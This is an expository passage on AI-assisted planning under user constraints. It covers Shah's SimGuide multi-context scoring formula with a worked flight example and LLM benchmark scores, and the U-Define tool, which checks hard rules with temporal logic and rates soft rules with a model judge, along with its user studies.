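A person may have different requirements as an employee and as a parent. Shah (2026), in *SimGuide*, represents each role as a separate context with its own priorities, hard constraints and soft constraints. The best plan is the one with the highest value of this sum, taken over all the contexts relevant to the task:

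Σ (1/rank) × [total weight of the priorities met − λ × number of soft constraints missed]

The plan must also meet every hard constraint in every relevant context. The most important context has rank 1, so its score counts in full, and the second-ranked context's score counts half. λ sets the penalty for missing a soft constraint.

Suppose a traveller's work context ranks first and their family context second. The work context has a hard constraint (arrive before a 9:00 meeting on Monday) and a priority with a weight of 0.6 (get a full night's sleep). The family context has a soft constraint (stay for Sunday dinner). If λ is 0.5, three flights score as follows.

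| Flight | Arrives in time | Full night's sleep | Sunday dinner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday afternoon | Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Sunday night | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Monday morning | No | Yes | Yes | 0.6, but not allowed |

The Monday flight has the highest sum, but it breaks the hard constraint, so the traveller should take the Sunday afternoon flight. If the hard constraints of two contexts contradict each other, no plan is allowed, and the agent has to say so.

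In Shah's tests, however, a language model reads the contexts in its prompt and writes a plan, with no solver to enforce this formula. GPT-4o then scores how well the plan meets the user's constraints. The tests cover 47 tasks and nine invented users.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged profile | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Separate contexts, no rule for conflicts | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
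| Separate contexts with a rule for conflicts | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |

The instruction to resolve conflicts in order of priority raised every model's score. Without that instruction, all three models did worse with separate contexts than with a merged profile, so the table does not support Shah's conclusion that separating the contexts also helps by itself.

The scores are also imprecise. When Claude graded a sample of the same plans, its scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 0.30, and the two graders' agreement on individual constraints was low (kappa = 0.29). Shah does not report violations of hard constraints separately, so the tests do not show how often the models treated those constraints as inviolable.

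### When users mark the rules themselves

*U-Define* avoids one source of misreading by having users label each rule as hard or soft. The tool then checks the two kinds differently:

- **Hard rules:** A language model translates the rule into temporal logic, which describes the order of events, and then back into plain language so that the user can confirm or delete it. A model checker, a program that examines every state of a plan, lists the rules that the plan breaks.
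- **Soft rules:** A model judge gives the plan one to five stars and explains the rating.

Another language model writes three candidate plans, and the tool puts first the one that breaks the fewest hard rules. Unlike a solver, the tool does not guarantee that any of the three is acceptable. The user can revise the rules and try again.

The researchers first tested the tool with 12 everyday users, who each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each participant tried four versions in random order: both hard and soft rules, only hard rules, only soft rules, and no rules. Participants rated the version with both as more useful and satisfying than the versions with only hard rules or no rules. Its ratings did not differ significantly from the soft-only version's, but participants needed fewer rounds of corrections than with soft rules alone. They made the fewest corrections with only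 hard rules, partly because each check took about three minutes, which discouraged them from experimenting.

Failures on hard rules reduced trust more than failures on soft rules because participants had expected the tool to enforce hard rules without exception. Six of the 12 were more frustrated when the tool mistranslated a hard rule or missed a violation. One called a repeated failure to check a single hard rule a "deal breaker". Participants expected soft rules to fail occasionally and could adjust the plan when that happened. This evidence comes from interviews, so it does not measure how much each kind of failure reduced trust.

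The star ratings could make matters worse. One participant asked how a plan that broke some hard rules could receive five stars. The judge had rated only the soft rules. With a gated score, the plan would have received no stars until it met every hard rule.

In a second study, six professionals used the full version for their own work, such as scheduling construction or allocating grant money. They relied mainly on hard rules, but many of those rules did not fit the tool's logic, which mainly handles the order of events. For example, "Stay within a $3,500 budget" requires arithmetic, and "permits take one month" requires measuring time. Checks failed more often than in the first study, and the professionals rated the tool's performance lower than the everyday users had. The researchers recommend telling users which part of a rule the checker has verified and which part rests on a less reliable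 check.
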